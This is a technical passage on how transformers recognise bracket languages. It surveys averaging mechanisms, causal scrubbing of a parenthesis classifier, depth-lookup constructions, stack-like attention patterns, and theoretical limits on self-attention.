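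The network divides by a position twice here, so a single error in a string of n symbols can leave a signal as small as 1/n², or 0.0001 for 100 symbols. Next-symbol-set prediction avoids this problem because it uses only legal strings.

### Averaging in trained transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a transformer can recognise Shuffle-k by averaging each bracket type separately. Each type has two coordinates, one for the average and one for its negative. The feed-forward layer sets negative values to zero, so the first coordinate is positive if brackets of that type are still open, and the second is positive if too many have closed. The averages for the Shuffle-2 string `([)]` are:

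| Symbol | Round brackets | Square brackets | Closing brackets that may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0 | `)` |
| `[` | 0.5 | 0.5 | `)` and `]` |
| `)` | 0 | 0.33 | `]` |
| `]` | 0 | 0 | none |

Like separate counters, separate averages cannot handle Dyck-2, because they do not record the order of the open brackets.

To see whether training finds this solution, they trained small transformers with at most four layers on next-symbol-set prediction. They compared networks with absolute position encodings, which add a vector for each position; relative encodings, which represent the distance between two positions; and no encodings. Networks without encodings get information about order only from the mask that hides later symbols. All the networks in the table were perfect at the training lengths. The table shows the share of longer strings with no prediction errors, averaged over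 the five best settings for each kind of network.

| Language | Length of test strings | LSTM | Mask only | Absolute encodings | Relative encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-2 | up to 2× training | 100% | 100% | 85.2% | 51.6% |
| Shuffle-2 | up to 3× training | 100% | 93.0% | 63.3% | 3.8% |
| a^n b^n c^n | up to 2× training | 100% | 100% | 62.1% | 31.3% |
| a^n b^n c^n | up to 3× training | 97.8% | 100% | 5.3% | 22.0% |

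On strings longer than those in training, a network with absolute encodings receives position vectors it was not trained on. A network with only the mask does not have this problem, and a plain average needs no position vectors. On Dyck-1 itself, both kinds of network were perfect even on the longest strings. The Shuffle-k strings came from a Dyck grammar, as in the LSTM experiments of Suzgun and colleagues, so no brackets crossed.

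In one of the smallest networks that generalised well, trained on Shuffle-2, the attention weights were nearly uniform, and the values for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. For each of the two bracket types, different coordinates of the attention output tracked the ratio of depth to position, with a correlation of about 0.99.

This is better evidence than a probe would give, because we can see from the weights and values how the ratio arises. Nobody altered the ratio to see whether the predictions would change, but a single layer with a single head was enough for these languages. In such a network, earlier symbols can affect a prediction only through the attention output, so if the head averages evenly over everything, the prediction has to depend on that average.

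They found a similar pattern in a network trained on Boolean expressions written with the operator first, such as "and, not, 0, 1". A counter for this language tracks how many more expressions are needed. An operator that takes three arguments raises the count by 2, one that takes one argument leaves it unchanged, and a 0 or 1 lowers it by 1. In the trained network, the value of the three-argument operator was almost three times that of the one-argument operator, whereas the counter's updates are 2 and 0. These are compatible because adding 1 to every value turns 2 and 0 into 3 and 1 and raises the average by 1, which a later layer can subtract.

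### Where a plain average fails

Unlike a counter machine, which can reset its counter, a single averaging layer cannot discard what it has already read. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this with a version of Dyck-1 in which the symbol # cancels everything before it. In a one-layer network with only the mask, moving the # earlier in the string leaves the final output unchanged, so the output cannot depend on which brackets the # cancels. One-layer networks got 45.1% of strings right at the training lengths. Two-layer networks got 100% right at those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings. With a second layer, a network could first mark the symbols after the # and then average over only those, but the experiment did not show whether the trained networks did this.

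A limit on nesting depth is harder to handle. In Dyck-(1, 2), no bracket may open once two are open, so the network has to distinguish `(` from `((`. A transformer with only the mask cannot, because the values in a run of identical symbols are all the same, and so is their average, however the head distributes its attention. The next layer again receives identical vectors, so adding layers does not help. In the first three rows of the `[([])` example, for instance, the output is 1 at every depth.

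The same argument rules out recognising strings with an even number of a's. It also rules out parity, because a string may consist entirely of 1s. The results show how often the networks made no errors:

| Language | Mask only, training lengths | Mask only, longer | Position encodings, training lengths | Position encodings, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1, 2) | 7.8% | 0.4% | 74.6% | 3.1% |
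| Dyck-(1, 4) | 36.9% | 15.6% | 90.2% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(1, 12) | 16.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 1.5% |
| Parity | 22.0% | 0% | 68.7% | 0% |
| Even number of a's | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

LSTMs scored 100% in every case. The transformers did well on Dyck-1, which requires an unbounded counter, but badly on versions that a small finite-state machine can recognise. The impossibility argument depends on every symbol being identical. It would no longer apply if the input had a start symbol, because that symbol's share of the average falls as the run gets longer.

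The perfect score for an even number of a's is misleading. When the researchers removed the residual connections, which carry each position's own vector past the attention step, accuracy with absolute encodings fell to 1.3%. The networks had evidently learned which position vectors belong to even positions. An encoding that alternates between −1 and +1 gave perfect accuracy on longer strings too, but it did not help the networks recognise multiples of four.

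Transformers did well on four of the seven Tomita grammars, small finite-state languages often used as a benchmark. They failed to generalise on the other three, all of which require counting in cycles, such as checking whether the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s is divisible by three.

### A parenthesis classifier that reads from the right

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied averaging in a transformer that classifies whole strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The network has three layers with two heads each and no mask, so every position can attend to the whole string. It gives its answer at a start symbol before the first parenthesis. It is 99.99% accurate on randomly generated strings. Its training data also included strings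 designed to be difficult. The network struggled on these, and the researchers left them out of their analysis.

The analysis began with a textbook procedure for checking whether brackets balance, which starts at the right-hand end with a count of zero, adds one for each `)` and subtracts one for each `(`. The string is balanced if the count ends at zero and never drops below zero. Reading from left to right would also work with the signs reversed, but this network works from the right, probably because it produces its output at the left-hand end.

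Closer study changed the hypothesis from a count to a proportion. Let p(i) be the share of opening parentheses in the part of the string from position i to the end. The network then needs two tests:

- the equal-count test, which a string passes if p(1) is exactly 0.5;
- the horizon test, which it passes if p(i) is never above 0.5.

| String | p(1), p(2), p(3), p(4) | Equal-count test | Horizon test |
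|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0.5, 0.33, 0, 0 | pass | pass |
| `())(` | 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 1 | pass | fail |
| `()))` | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | fail | pass |
| `)(()` | 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0 | pass | fail |

This is the same mechanism as before with a different scale, because the average of +1s and −1s is 2p − 1.

A head in the first layer computes the proportion. Without a mask, it has to learn from position encodings to attend mainly to the right. When the current symbol is an opening parenthesis, the head's attention hardly depends on whether the other symbols are opening or closing. It spreads its attention over the current and later positions, with some on earlier ones. The vectors it adds for opening and closing parentheses point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. Its output therefore moves along a single line as p changes.

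The clean pattern holds only at opening parentheses, but that is enough for the horizon test. If there are too many opening parentheses from some closing parenthesis onwards, the excess is even larger from the next position onwards, so moving right always leads to an opening parenthesis that also fails the test.

According to the hypothesis, three later heads use these proportions. One head in the second layer and one in the third perform the equal-count test, and the other head in the third layer performs the horizon test. The equal-count heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. This check is redundant, because a string that starts with `)` always fails one of the two tests.

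The researchers first measured how far each third-layer head pushed the answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". Both heads gave the expected signals for balanced strings and for strings that failed only the equal-count test. But for about half of the strings that failed only the horizon test, the equal-count head signalled "unbalanced" when it should have signalled "balanced". The horizon head sometimes signalled "balanced" for strings that failed both tests. The hypothesis was therefore at best incomplete, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the network's performance it explained.

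### Causal scrubbing

Their method, causal scrubbing, treats a hypothesis as a list of changes that should do no harm. If a head only carries out the equal-count test, its output on one string that passes should be as good as its output on any other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference string and note its correct label.
2. For each component in the hypothesis, pick a random string that agrees with the reference on the feature the component is supposed to compute. Use the component's activation on that string.
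3. Work backwards through the network, doing the same for any earlier components that the hypothesis mentions. For everything it calls irrelevant, use activations from random strings.
4. Calculate the loss against the reference label, and average over many repetitions.

Suppose the reference is `(())`. The equal-count heads might receive `)()(`, which has two parentheses of each kind, and the horizon head might receive `()))`, which passes the horizon test. Both strings are unbalanced, but under the simplest version of the hypothesis, which omits the check on the first parenthesis, the network should still answer "balanced". Causal scrubbing, unlike a typical interchange intervention, makes all the supposedly harmless swaps at once and checks whether the network still performs well.

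Chan and colleagues use activations from other strings because setting a component to zero, or to its average value, can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally and can hide the component's role. In their example, a network has a backup module that takes over whenever the main module outputs zero. Setting the main module to zero would therefore make it seem irrelevant. Replacing its output with a random but realistic one would not trigger the backup, so performance would drop and reveal the main module's role.

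They report the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

(loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss).

The original loss is 0.0003, and randomly reassigning the correct labels among the strings raises it to 4.30. A perfect hypothesis would therefore score 100%, and one unrelated to the network's workings should score about 0%.

### What each refinement changed

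| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads test for equal counts and one tests the horizon | 88% |
| The equal-count heads also check that the first parenthesis is open | 93% |
| These heads also get the count from the averaging head's output at the first parenthesis | 88% |
| The horizon head combines separate tests at each position (without the claim about the averaging head's output) | 77% |
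| The same, with a corrected proportion | 84% |
| The claims about both kinds of head together | 72% |

Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score from 88% to 93%. Most of the gain was on balanced strings, whose loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65, because the equal-count heads no longer received strings like `)()(` in place of balanced ones. But the 88% score alone was not enough to tell that the hypothesis was missing anything. Causal scrubbing only slightly penalises a hypothesis for naming a feature that usually agrees with the true one.

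The next hypothesis concerns where the equal-count heads get their information. Its score of 88% shows that other paths through the network also matter. When the researchers replaced the averaging head's output with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%, so the claim that the equal-count heads depend on the averaging head accounts for only four percentage points. The network's performance hardly changed when the researchers kept only the part of the averaging head's output that p predicts and took the rest from other strings. This supports the idea that the information lies along a single direction.

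The horizon head was harder to explain. The hypothesis treats the head's input at each position as a separate test, so the researchers drew a different random string for each of up to 40 positions. If the input at one position contained a sign of imbalance that the hypothesis had missed, the head could make the network reject the whole string. The network rejected far too many balanced strings, and its loss on them reached 3.61.

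Part of the trouble was the attention that the averaging head gives to earlier positions. The researchers corrected for it with an adjusted proportion,

b × (share of opening parentheses before position i) + (1 − b) × (share from position i onwards),

where b is the attention given to earlier positions. This raised the score from 77% to 84%.

The algorithm classifies every string correctly despite the leak. If a string has equal counts, an excess of opening parentheses on one side of a position means a shortage on the other. The head gives the earlier part less than its proportional share of attention, so the later part determines whether the result is above or below 0.5. In `())(`, for example, the share of opening parentheses is 1/3 before the last position and 1 from it onwards. If b is 0.5, the adjusted proportion there is 0.67, which correctly signals a failure. When the counts are unequal,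 the adjusted test can miss a failure, but the equal-count heads reject the string anyway. This helps explain why the horizon head let through some strings that failed both tests.

The combined hypothesis scored 72%, with a loss of 1.22, roughly the sum of the losses from its two halves. It omits the second head in the second layer. Some evidence suggests that this head detects certain horizon failures and passes that information to the equal-count head, which would explain the unexpected "unbalanced" signals.

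A higher score does not always mean a better hypothesis. In one variant, Chan and colleagues split the horizon head's input into several terms and drew a separate string for each. This was a more specific claim, so the score should have fallen, but in the version without the adjusted proportion it rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing terms from different strings had diluted stray signs of imbalance. The researchers did not consider this a real improvement, and they suggest letting an adversary choose which terms must come from the same string.

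*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a related weakness, using artificial graphs with a known structure. Scrubbing can improve the results on some inputs and worsen them on others, so a wrong hypothesis can recover the full loss on average.

### Worse than a constant guess

The percentages look less impressive when compared with a model that ignores its input. Since 26% of the random strings are balanced, a model that always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed network's loss under the combined hypothesis was 1.22, about twice as high. On the scale of loss recovered, the constant guess would score about 87%, which is higher than both scores for the horizon head alone and almost as high as the two scores of 88%, so only the 93% score is clearly better.

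One of the authors pointed this out after publication and conceded that the write-up should have included the comparison, but argued that the scrubbed network is still very confident. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Giving the correct answer a probability of 1% produces a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. A network can therefore classify many strings correctly and still have a higher loss than a model that always guesses 50%. The author expected that rescaling alone would make the scrubbed network's output much better than the constant guess, but gave no measurements.

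Chan and colleagues compare against shuffled labels because they want to account for the guesses the network makes, including its confidence, and a constant guess explains none of them. But this baseline also makes a single percentage hard to interpret, and they acknowledge that the scores are useful mainly for comparing one hypothesis with another. The evidence that the first-layer head computes an average does not depend on these scores, because it comes from the head's attention pattern and the vectors it adds. The scores are evidence about how the later heads use that average, which is still only partly explained.

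## How transformers find the matching bracket by attention

With several bracket types, a transformer has to retrieve the most recent bracket that is still open, the top of the stack, to determine which type must close next. The depth and separate averages for each type are not enough, because they do not record the order of the open brackets. However, the transformer can use the depth to find the top of the stack.

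If every opening bracket is labelled with the depth just after it, the top of the stack is the latest opening bracket whose label equals the current depth. For example, when the current depth is 2, the bracket on top raised the depth from 1 to 2. It is still open, so the depth has not fallen below 2 since then. Every later opening bracket therefore has a label of 3 or more.

### Looking up a bracket by its depth

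*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule to construct a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck-(k, m). The first layer computes the depth by averaging, as in the previous section, and the second uses the depth to find the matching bracket.

The depth cannot serve as query and key in the form of a plain number. Attention scores are dot products, so a query of 2 would score 2, 4 and 6 against keys of 1, 2 and 3, and the deepest bracket would always win. The first layer therefore uses layer normalisation to turn each depth d into a point on a circle,

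(cos θ(d), sin θ(d)), where θ(d) = arctan(d / (m + 2 − d)).

The dot product of two such points is 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10m²) if they differ. When position i attends to position j, the score in a string of n symbols is

20m² × (dot product of the two depth codes) + 2 × (1 if j is an opening bracket, otherwise 0) + j/n.

The first term is large enough that a bracket at the wrong depth can never win. The second rules out closing brackets, and the third breaks ties in favour of the latest position. Here are the scores for `[([])`, with m = 3 and n = 5:

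| Position | Symbol | Depth | Score from position 4 | Score from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | 1 | 171.7 | **182.2** |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | **182.4** | 171.9 |
| 3 | `[` | 3 | 168.8 | 135.8 |
| 4 | `]` | 2 | 180.8 | 170.3 |
| 5 | `)` | 1 | masked | 181.0 |

Position 4 retrieves the `(` at position 2, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. Position 5 retrieves the `[` at position 1, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. The second layer's feed-forward part also allows any opening bracket if the depth is below m. At depth 0 the head retrieves a start symbol placed before the string, which means the string may end.

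Yao and colleagues describe the network as using soft attention, but the lookup head attends only to the position with the highest score. With ordinary softmax weights, position 5 would put about 77% of its attention on the right bracket and most of the rest on itself. If two opening brackets are at the same depth, their scores differ only in the j/n term, so in a long string they would get almost equal weights. Softmax can imitate the hard choice if the network multiplies all scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than n. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) derives the required size of such a factor from the gap between the highest score and the others.

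To recognise whole strings, the network must check that each closing bracket has the right partner. In this version, attention at a closing bracket uses the depth just before the bracket instead of the depth just after it. In the example, position 4 would use depth 3 and find its partner, the `[` at position 3. A third layer then collects any errors.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can recognise Dyck-(2, 2) only if its width grows in proportion to the length of the string. A recurrent network of fixed size can recognise Dyck-(2, 2) at any length.

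### Memory without pushing or popping

After `[([])`, a stack machine holds a single `[`. The transformer removes nothing, so it still has vectors for all five symbols, including the brackets that have already closed. The lookup skips closed brackets because a later opening bracket or a different depth rules them out. The transformer therefore uses the input itself as memory and depth as the address. The state-space construction of Sarrof and colleagues also uses depth as an address, but overwrites the old bracket at each depth.

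A recurrent network needs memory that grows in proportion to m log k. In the two-layer transformer, each position stores only one bracket and its depth, so the number of units per position grows with log k, regardless of m. But the transformer keeps a vector for every symbol, and its running time grows with the square of the length n. It also needs numbers with about log n bits. Yao and colleagues prove that hard-attention networks with less precision cannot recognise even Dyck-(k, 2), essentially because they could not tell n positions apart.

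The two mechanisms should also fail differently. If a recurrent network fails to pop a bracket, the stack is wrong from then on. In the two-layer transformer, each position does its own lookup, so a wrong retrieval at position 4 doesn't affect the one at position 5.

### Stripping matched pairs layer by layer

Yao and colleagues also construct a recogniser that never computes depth. It has m + 1 layers and uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. Each position has one bit for whether its bracket has been matched and another for whether an error has been detected there.

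In each of the first m layers, one head retrieves the nearest unmatched bracket to the left and another retrieves the nearest to the right. The left-hand head scores position j as j/n, minus 1 if j is already matched, so the nearest unmatched bracket gets the highest score and every matched bracket scores lower than any unmatched one. The layer then compares each opening bracket with the bracket retrieved from its right, and each closing bracket with the one retrieved from its left. If the two are an opening bracket followed by a closing bracket of the same type, the layer marks both as matched; if the closing bracket is of a different type, it records an error at both positions. If both brackets are opening or both are closing, nothing changes.

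For the complete string `[([])]` with m = 3, the layers do the following:

| Layer | Pair that becomes matched | Brackets still unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` and `]` at positions 3 and 4 | `[()]` |
| 2 | `(` and `)` at positions 2 and 5 | `[]` |
| 3 | `[` and `]` at positions 1 and 6 | none |
| 4 | checks for errors and unmatched brackets | none |

In `([)]`, the first layer pairs the `[` with the `)` and records an error because their types differ. A string nested more than m deep still has unmatched brackets after m layers, so the last layer rejects it.

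Yang and colleagues give a step-by-step version for Dyck-(1, 2), and *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) rebuilds it from the components of a formal verification framework. This method needs an extra layer for each level of nesting, whereas depth lookup needs only two layers to generate strings at any depth. The heads must also attend to the right, which ordinary language models cannot do.

### How well trained transformers do

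These constructions show that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces networks that perform as well, Yao and colleagues trained transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 symbols. They evaluated them on strings of up to 1,400 symbols and measured only how accurately the networks predicted the type of each closing bracket.

With two or more layers, the networks were almost perfect at the training lengths with any of the three position encodings. On longer strings, only the networks that received position i as a single number, i/6,000, stayed almost perfect. Those with learned vectors or the usual sine and cosine waves did much worse, because they had not been trained on the encodings for positions beyond 700.

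Yao and colleagues then tested 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 to 15. In every language, two-layer transformers with the single-number encoding scored above 99.9% at the training lengths and above 94% on longer strings. One-layer LSTMs with at most 50 units scored below 80% on the three languages that combined many bracket types with deep nesting.

They see this as confirmation that transformers need less memory. On Dyck-(8, 10), the transformer passed 90% on long strings with a width of 20 and 95% with a width of 30, while the LSTM needed widths of 40 and 50. But these widths are per layer, and the transformer has two layers, so it uses 40 and 60 numbers per symbol in total. Its advantage therefore depends on whether memory is counted per layer or across all layers.

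More recent results also show that small networks are enough. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), transformers with two layers and one head reached at least 98.2% accuracy on Dyck-(20, 10) for bracket pairs at least ten positions apart. The need for a second layer is consistent with depth lookup, but accuracy alone cannot show that a network has learned it.

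### Attention to the top of the stack

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had already looked at the attention patterns of trained networks. They trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer to predict the set of symbols that could come next, using strings of up to 50 symbols with no explicit limit on depth. They compared these with LSTMs of about the same size, 1.6 million parameters, and trained some networks with a start symbol in front of every string and others without one. The table shows the share of strings in which every prediction was right.

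| Language | Length | Transformer without start symbol | Transformer with start symbol | LSTM without start symbol | LSTM with start symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 76–100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck-1 | 102–126 | 98.9% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Dyck-2 | 76–100 | 14.5% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| Dyck-2 | 102–126 | under 1% | 58.8% | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Dyck-3 | 76–100 | 32.6% | 93.2% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
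| Dyck-3 | 102–126 | 5.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| Dyck-4 | 76–100 | 42.9% | 93.8% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| Dyck-4 | 102–126 | 9.1% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 55.9% |

The start symbol greatly helped the transformers when there were several bracket types, but slightly hurt the LSTMs. An attention head can attend to the start symbol when no bracket is open, so the symbol can represent an empty stack. On Dyck-1, transformers with the start symbol and LSTMs were both perfect or nearly perfect. Elsewhere, these transformers beat the LSTMs except on the longer Dyck-2 strings.

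With more bracket types, the transformers tended to improve on long strings while the LSTMs got worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues noticed that some training strings for the larger languages used only a few of the available types. They suggest that transformers, unlike LSTMs, benefit from this variety.

In the second layer of the transformers with a start symbol, each symbol put nearly all of its attention on either the last unmatched opening bracket, which could be the symbol itself, or the start symbol. To measure how consistent this pattern was, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a real stack alongside the network. After each closing bracket, they removed the top entry and noted which bracket was now on top. They called the attention compatible with a stack if at least one head gave its highest weight to this new top bracket at every closing bracket in the string. They left out closing brackets that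 emptied the stack, to keep the comparison with the other transformers fair.

With the start symbol, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths and remained high on longer strings. Across lengths from 50 to 100, compatibility correlated with accuracy at about 0.9 or higher. Without the start symbol, transformers were nearly perfect on Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 symbols, even though their compatibility was almost zero. A transformer can therefore solve the task at the training lengths without attending to the top of the stack.

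### Why the pattern fits both accounts

The latest opening bracket at the current depth is always the top of the stack, so on every legal string attention should land on the same symbol whether the network looks up depth or uses a stack. A compatibility score of 100% therefore supports both explanations equally, although Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the network performs computations similar to those of a stack automaton.

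Yao and colleagues argue that their construction explains the pattern. It could also explain why the pattern was less consistent in deeply nested strings, since a code for depth may not extend to depths that were rare or absent in training. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests on Dyck-2, accuracy with the start symbol fell from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. But a stack with limited capacity could produce a similar decline.

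The two accounts differ in how the second layer finds the bracket. Depth lookup requires the first layer to supply a depth code, so changing that code should redirect attention. If position 4 in `[([])` received the code for depth 1, its attention should move from `(` to the `[` at position 1. Neither study tried this, so the evidence for depth lookup so far is that it can be built from standard components and matches the observed attention. Later experiments that intervene on the networks can test it more directly.

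### Hahn's limit on long strings

The success of these networks seems to conflict with an earlier theorem. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers of fixed size cannot handle Dyck-2 properly on long enough strings. Hahn gave separate proofs for hard and soft attention.

With hard attention, a head can attend to only the few symbols with the highest scores. Hahn shows that choosing a small share of the symbols can fix where every head attends, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. For Dyck-1, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string all opening brackets and the last fifth all closing brackets. The middle still determines whether the string is balanced, but the output doesn't depend on most of it, so the network must misclassify some strings. Dyck-2 contains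 the same problem, so these networks can't recognize it either.

Soft attention gives every symbol some weight, but the weight of any one symbol shrinks as the string grows. If all scores lie between −A and A, no symbol in a string of length n can receive more than

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1).

If attention scores lie between −3 and 3, a single symbol among 10,000 gets at most about 4% of the attention. Hahn proves that, as a result, changing one symbol other than the last changes the final output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length.

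Suppose a long prefix ends in a closing bracket and leaves an opening round bracket on top of the stack. Replacing that round bracket with a square one changes the only legal closing bracket from `)` to `]`, but hardly changes the network's output. The network must therefore give the two closing brackets nearly the same probabilities in both cases, so its loss on the choice between them approaches that of a coin toss.

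This proof assumes that the numbers of layers and heads are fixed, that the weights and position encodings do not grow with the string's length, and that every function between the attention steps is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning it can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a fixed factor.

The soft-attention result limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy. A network that always gives the right bracket a probability of 50.01% makes no mistakes, but its loss is almost as high as a coin toss's. Hahn also notes that the results are asymptotic and that, for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that is perfect up to that length. The theorem alone therefore does not explain why trained networks began to fail at around 100 symbols.

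### Ways around the limit

Hahn's hard-attention proof fails when nesting depth is limited. The proof fills a fifth of the string with opening brackets and relies on this leaving open whether the string is legal. In Dyck-(k, m), however, a run of m + 1 opening brackets already makes a string illegal. The proof therefore does not rule out the layer-by-layer recogniser of Yao and colleagues.

The soft-attention proof still applies when depth is limited. In a string made of `[` followed by a thousand copies of `()`, the depth never exceeds 2, but the next closing bracket must be `]`, and changing the first symbol to `(` would make it `)`. To predict that bracket confidently, a network must therefore break one of the proof's other assumptions. The lookup head does this by choosing a single position or by using scores that grow with the length of the string.

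Layer normalisation breaks the assumption of Lipschitz continuity because it can turn a tiny difference into a large one. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses this to prove that if a transformer with layer normalisation recognises a language correctly but with little confidence, it can be made arbitrarily confident on inputs of any length. Suppose the transformer's output before the final step is a small number s. An added layer sets all coordinates to zero except two, which hold s and −s, and normalises the result. The two coordinates then have a fixed size and only their signs depend on s, so a small s no longer limits the network's confidence.

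This works perfectly only if layer normalisation omits the small constant that real implementations add to the variance. When Chiang and Cholak included the constant in hand-built networks for two simpler languages, parity and strings that begin with a 1, the loss was lower than without normalisation but still grew with string length.

Chiang and Cholak also studied how transformers find a single symbol in a long string. Recognising strings that begin with a 1 requires attending to only one position, yet trained transformers could fail on strings longer than those in training. Suppose the right position has a score of 5 and all others have 0. The right position gets 75% of the attention among 50 positions but only 13% among 1,000. Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply all scores by log n, where n is the length of the string. If we choose the scale so that the share at 50 positions is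 still 75%, the share at 1,000 rises to 87%. The scaling improved generalisation to longer strings and also helped in machine translation. They did not test it on brackets, but finding one bracket among thousands raises the same difficulty.

Yao and colleagues' two-layer network can generate Dyck-k with nesting of any depth if its precision grows with the length of the string. To do this, they replace the depth limit m with the string length n in the depth code. Hahn's proof does not apply because the normalisation step can magnify differences by a factor that grows with n. But the codes for neighbouring depths become very close together. For strings of 1,000 symbols, their dot product can differ from 1 by less than a millionth. The construction also needs n as part of its input, and Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find it.

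### Depth lookup without position encodings

Position encodings caused most of the failures on longer strings, so it would help if a network could do without them. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, prove that a start symbol and a mask that hides later symbols can replace them. The network averages evenly over the symbols so far and gets the position from the start symbol's share of that average, as in the Dyck-1 construction described by Yang and colleagues.

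Their three-layer network generates Dyck-k without a depth limit. The first layer computes the position, the second computes the depth, and the third uses both to find the bracket that must close next. The width grows only with log k. A version that recognises whole strings takes five layers, because it also has to match each closing bracket with its partner, whose depth is one higher, and check the results over the whole string.

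A network can create a substitute for the start symbol if the first two symbols of the string are different. This condition excludes runs of identical symbols, on which the mask-only networks also failed in Dyck-(1, 2).

Hayakawa and Sato trained transformers on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 840. Networks with position encodings did better at the training lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings. Accuracy fell only slightly in networks without position encodings. These results agree with the theory, but the proofs assume unlimited precision and an unusual design with layer normalisation inside the feed-forward part of each layer.

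The start symbol made no noticeable difference in these experiments, although it had been decisive for Ebrahimi and colleagues. The networks may have created a substitute for it, as the proofs allow. Unlike Ebrahimi and colleagues, Hayakawa and Sato also scored only the choice among closing brackets, so their networks never had to detect that no bracket was open, which is where a start symbol should help most.

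## Why equally accurate transformers can have different attention patterns

Ebrahimi and colleagues found attention that landed on the top of the stack. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that not every transformer that handles brackets well works this way. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole string can be enough. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one part of a network in isolation, such as a single attention map or weight matrix.

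### Closed pairs must cancel

Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no effect on what may come later, but a softmax head still gives both brackets some weight. Wen and colleagues asked what must happen to the pair's contributions to the head's output for the network to predict perfectly on inputs of every length.

They consider two-layer transformers with one head per layer, whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let s(b, c) be the second-layer head's score for bracket b when it attends from closing bracket c, and let v(b) be b's value vector with its mean subtracted. Before normalisation, b adds exp(s(b, c))·v(b) to the head's output. An opening bracket a and its partner a′ therefore cancel if

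exp(s(a, c))·v(a) + exp(s(a′, c))·v(a′) = 0.

The two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. Since those lengths do not depend on c, the ratio of the weights cannot depend on c either, so s(a, c) − s(a′, c) must be the same for every closing bracket c. Written with the first layer's output vectors e and the key and query matrices K and Q, this is the balance condition:

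(e(a) − e(a′))ᵀ Kᵀ Q (e(c₁) − e(c₂)) = 0

for every matched pair a, a′ and any two closing brackets c₁ and c₂.

This allows many attention patterns. An opening bracket can always get three times the weight of its partner if the partner's value vector is three times as long. The head can also give more weight to round brackets than to square ones, or to shallow brackets than to deep ones, and these differences can change with c, as long as the ratio between the weights of a and a′ stays the same.

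The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool that shows the limits of finite-state machines by repeating part of a string. Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open, and insert n copies of some matched pair. If r is the contribution of the original prefix and p that of one inserted pair, the normalised output of the head is

(r + n·p) / |r + n·p|.

Unless p is zero, this approaches p/|p| as n grows, and r disappears. But only r depends on which bracket is on top of the stack. Suppose r is (1, 0) when a round bracket is on top and (−1, 0) when a square one is, and each pair adds (0, 0.01). After 10,000 pairs, the normalised outputs are about (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). The rest of the network computes a continuous function, so with enough pairs it must give practically the same prediction in both cases. The pair's contribution therefore has to be exactly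 zero. (The proof also assumes that no bracket has a value vector of zero, since such brackets would put no constraint on the scores.)

### How uniform attention can solve Dyck

If K and Q are zero, every score is zero and the balance condition holds automatically. The head then computes a plain average, as in the depth calculation, but with a separate coordinate for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to its coordinate, and its partner subtracts 1 from the same coordinate. For `[([])`, the sums are:

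| Symbol read | Depth | `[` at depth 1 | `(` at depth 2 | `[` at depth 3 | Closing bracket that may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | `]` |
| `(` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | `)` |
| `[` | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | `]` |
| `]` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | `)` |
| `)` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | `]` |

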